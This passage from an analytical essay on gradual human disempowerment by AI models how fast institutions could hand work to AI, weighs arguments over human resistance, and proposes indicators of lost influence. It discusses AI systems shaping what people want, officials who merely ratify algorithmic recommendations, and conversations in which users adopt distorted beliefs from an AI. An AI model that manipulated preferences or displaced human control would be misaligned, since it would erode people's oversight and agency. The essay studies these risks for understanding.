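Someone who cares mainly about what the future contains might accept all four outcomes. But values alone are not enough to rule out disempowerment, because in the first two outcomes people decide nothing that matters. Separate institutions are not enough either, because the towns and schools in the third outcome could flourish and still have no say over the economy around them. Kulveit and colleagues describe many Indigenous cultures in North America this way.

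Agency is therefore the best test of whether people have survived absorption with their influence intact. It is harder to check than the other two because AI systems may shape what people want, as the biased writing assistant did on a small scale. People could then get everything they ask for without being in control. Separate institutions make agency easier to check, though it can exist without them. In a school or newsroom that works without AI, people can form opinions to compare with those AI systems offer. A hospital that sometimes examines patients without AI can find out whether its doctors still know how.

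## Speed, warning and human resistance

A hospital can retrain doctors who are losing skill if it notices early enough. People could likewise reverse a wider loss of influence if they noticed it while they could still act. How long they would have depends on how fast institutions hand work to AI, which could happen much faster than one human population replaces another.

### From generations to budget cycles

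In the prehistoric models, populations change as people are born and die, so modellers count time in generations of about 25 years. An institution can change whenever it hires staff, buys software or sets a budget. Suppose a tax office uses AI for 1 per cent of its work, and the ratio of AI work to human work grows by a tenth with every budget. AI would do 99 per cent of the work after about 96 budgets, according to the replacement-time formula. That would take 96 years with annual budgets and 24 with quarterly ones. If the ratio grew by a tenth every human generation instead, it would take 2,400 years.

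| Relative gain per cycle | Cycles, from 1% to 99% | Human generations | Annual cycles | Quarterly cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 188 | 4,700 years | 188 years | 47 years |
| 10% | 96 | 2,400 years | 96 years | 24 years |
| 25% | 41 | 1,000 years | 41 years | 10 years |

The conversion is rough, because a tax office can reverse a bad purchase in its next budget, while the loss of a Neanderthal band was permanent. Cycles also vary within one office, which might cancel a software subscription within a month but have a five-year contract for its computers. Copying could also make the gain much larger than 10 per cent.

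Shorter cycles also leave less time to respond. Suppose people become alarmed when AI does 10 per cent of the work, and the office can no longer manage without it at 50 per cent. Both figures are invented, since nobody knows where such thresholds lie. Going from 10 to 50 per cent takes 23 cycles. That is nearly 600 years if each cycle is a human generation, 23 years if it is an annual budget, and less than six years if it is a quarterly one. A law that took ten years to pass would arrive before the 50 per cent mark with annual budgets, but after it with quarterly ones.

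### Whether the rate would stay constant

The formula assumes that the gain per cycle never changes, but AI's abilities are growing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, mainly on software tasks. At that rate, they grow about tenfold between one annual budget and the next. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

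A modest yearly rise in the gain would make replacement much faster. If the tax office's gain started at 10 per cent and grew by a tenth each year, to 11 per cent, then 12.1 and so on, replacement would take 27 years instead of 96.

However, a time horizon ten times as long does not mean that organisations hand over ten times as much work to AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and knowledge of what went before. Some tenfold increases are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models are also weaker at work that needs judgement. METR asked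 models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The difference shows up in AI companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those AI could do at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it could do at Google. If real work followed the same trend as the tests, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the delay would grow.

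AI progress may be speeding up. The nonprofit METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's summary of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to three times as fast.

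Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Suppose that AI could do every office's work tomorrow, but that only a tenth of the offices still relying on people could reorganise in any one year. The share of offices that had reorganised would take about 44 years to rise from 1 to 99 per cent, and better models would not shorten that time.

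This is a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals, courts and ministries, but a weaker one in markets where new firms can use AI from the start and have nothing to reorganise. People also have good reasons to remove some bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out whether drug testing could be faster, which might save many lives. But reforms like this would remove some of the delay that gives people time to respond.

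### What people inside the change could notice

With a fitness gap of 10 per cent, a person who lived for 50 years, or two generations, would have seen the newcomers' share rise by about five percentage points at most. Among 20 neighbouring bands, that is one more band of newcomers, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. If replacement happened along a moving frontier, people there would have seen their neighbours vanish and strangers settle in their place. They could hardly have known that the same thing was happening across a continent.

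If the gain per cycle were the same and each cycle took a year, AI's share of an office's work would rise from 10 to 83 per cent during a 40-year career. Anyone who worked there would notice, and modern societies also keep statistics. Faster change is therefore easier to see, though it leaves less time to act.

But people may see the change without regarding it as a loss. Suppose an economy grows by 5 per cent a year while the share of it that people direct shrinks by 3 per cent a year. After 40 years, people direct twice as much as at the start, but their share has fallen to 30 per cent of what it was. The recent American figures, in which hourly pay rose while labour's share of income fell, show a similar pattern on a much smaller scale, whatever its cause.

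Institutions can also look unchanged, since people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines a future in which elections continue but representatives merely ratify what algorithms recommend. Governments in this scenario keep rushing to help visibly collapsing industries and so neglect people's slower loss of economic influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry about armed forces, where small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority. These arguments concern what could happen and do not show that it has begun.

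### Jedlička's critique

In the imaginary tax office example, nobody goes on strike or votes for a government that limits AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the same omission in gradual disempowerment scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. In these scenarios, every feedback loop reinforces the danger, and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Yet disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

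Resistance could change where the process ends as well as how long it takes. Suppose the tax office's gain starts at 10 per cent, but each ten-point rise in AI's percentage share of the work provokes strikes and rules that cut the gain by 2.5 percentage points. The gain then reaches zero when AI does 40 per cent of the work, and its share stops growing. The result resembles coexistence in the Lotka–Volterra equations, except that people are protected by their own resistance rather than by a separate food supply.

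Jedlička expects these reactions to vary between people and between countries. People who feel that AI is restricting their freedom may try to win it back, while others may grow attached to AI companions. Workers whose jobs depend on AI companies could side with those companies against people who have lost their jobs. The European Union's stronger social protections may soften the effects of job losses, and the Chinese government can control the technology and public debate about it more tightly. A single worldwide slide into disempowerment is therefore less likely than a range of outcomes in different places.

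Fear of powerful AI could also lead people to redirect its development before it arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", in contrast to the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive. Predicting disempowerment could then prompt people to prevent it, which would make the prediction false.

The historical cases are better evidence that people will resist than that their resistance will succeed. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct effect, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. Disempowerment might also continue for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out.

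### Why resistance might weaken

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people resist through the same systems in which they are losing influence. Voters who want to protect their jobs need a government that responds to them, but a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has a strong reason to keep those companies growing. Strikers need an employer who suffers when they stop work. Campaigners need to reach the public, and AI systems may select much of what the public reads. Pressure in one system can therefore weaken resistance in the others. An open revolt might face security forces that no longer need human soldiers.

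At the tax office, weaker resistance would let AI's share settle higher. If each ten points of AI's share cut the gain by only 1.25 points, the share would settle at 80 per cent instead of 40. If resistance kept weakening as AI spread, the share might never settle. Much of the disagreement is therefore over whether AI provokes opposition faster than it removes people's means of opposing it.

Jedlička's objection is strong in the early stages, when employers still need most of their staff and a strike can stop production. The reply to it may become stronger over time. Moon and Boudreaux's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026) describes theories in which people who have given up too many decisions no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to take them back. Sahoo similarly argues that delegating work to AI erodes the abilities people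 would need to resist it. If this is right, a little early resistance could achieve more than a mass movement 20 years later.

*Gradual Disempowerment* may also overestimate people's present ability to correct their institutions. The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that the paper's framework depends on societies already being aligned enough for such corrections to work. If societies are not that aligned, people have less leverage to lose but also start from a weaker position.

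### Pushback so far

Some opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to corrupt the data that developers use for training. Jedlička cites a 2026 report of such data poisoning, as well as union bargaining and strikes in creative industries over rules for AI, but accepts that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

Rules and professional resistance have probably slowed AI more. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. These cases support Jedlička because they show that people can hold back a technology even where it outperforms them. However, a ban on AI legal advice mainly protects lawyers' work. It gives no one else more influence over the law, and it may reduce the influence of people who cannot afford a lawyer.

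Limits on AI output can also arise without anyone setting out to defend human influence, as arXiv's cap on submissions did.

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some support to both sides. METR, an outside organisation, examined a leading AI company and published its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Competition between companies therefore limited what the public could learn from an outside check, which is the kind of effect of one system on another that Kulveit and colleagues describe. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

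### Indicators of lost influence

Moon and Boudreaux report that there is no widely accepted way to measure how far AI has eroded human decision-making. Figures on AI use are the easiest to collect, and a public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, brings together economic, cultural and social indicators. But *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, argues that many proposed measures do not distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, a programmer who has AI write all their code may have more control over what they build than before.

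*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or let the AI make personal decisions that should reflect their own values. Some users asked for every message they should send to a romantic partner and appeared to send them unchanged. The most common severe problem, a risk of badly distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

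In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users also rated the moderate or severe cases more highly than average, so user satisfaction would be a poor warning sign.

The study covers individuals in single conversations, whereas the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent and affects whole institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If these teams win business while their work reflects their members' values less and less, the economy could drift away from what people want even though people still have jobs.

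Moon and Boudreaux look at collective decisions instead, and propose measures based on coalitions, or groups of decision-makers who act together. On a committee of five that decides by majority, for example, three people can outvote two AI systems. If an AI system replaces one of the people, the human share of seats falls only from 60 to 40 per cent, but the AI systems can now decide everything without human agreement.

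Each indicator would miss something:

| Indicator | Warning sign | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | A lasting fall | Influence through votes or ownership, and causes other than AI |
| AI's share of text, code or decisions | A steady rise | Whether people still understand and direct the work |
| Time horizons | Success at longer and less clearly defined tasks | Whether organisations actually hand those tasks over |
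| Disempowering conversations | A rising rate among similar users | Loss of influence in firms and governments |
| Coalitions | AI systems can decide without any human vote | People who have a vote but always follow AI advice |
| How often officials overrule AI | A rate close to zero | Whether the AI is usually right or the officials have stopped checking |
| Time needed to resume work without AI | It grows from year to year | Whether competitors or rival states would allow a real return |

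If an agency's officials rarely overrule AI, the agency could test whether they still check the advice by inserting some recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch. The test would not show whether officials have the power to change the policy behind the advice.

Of these, the time needed to resume work without AI is the closest to a measure of irreversibility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence together with the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. A ministry could test the second part by switching off its AI systems once a year and timing how long it takes to resume normal work. If that time rose from two weeks to six months over five years, the ministry's ability to return to working without AI would be shrinking, even if ministers still signed every decision. The exercise would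 still underestimate the difficulty, because one ministry can borrow trained staff from others, which would be impossible if they all had to switch at once.
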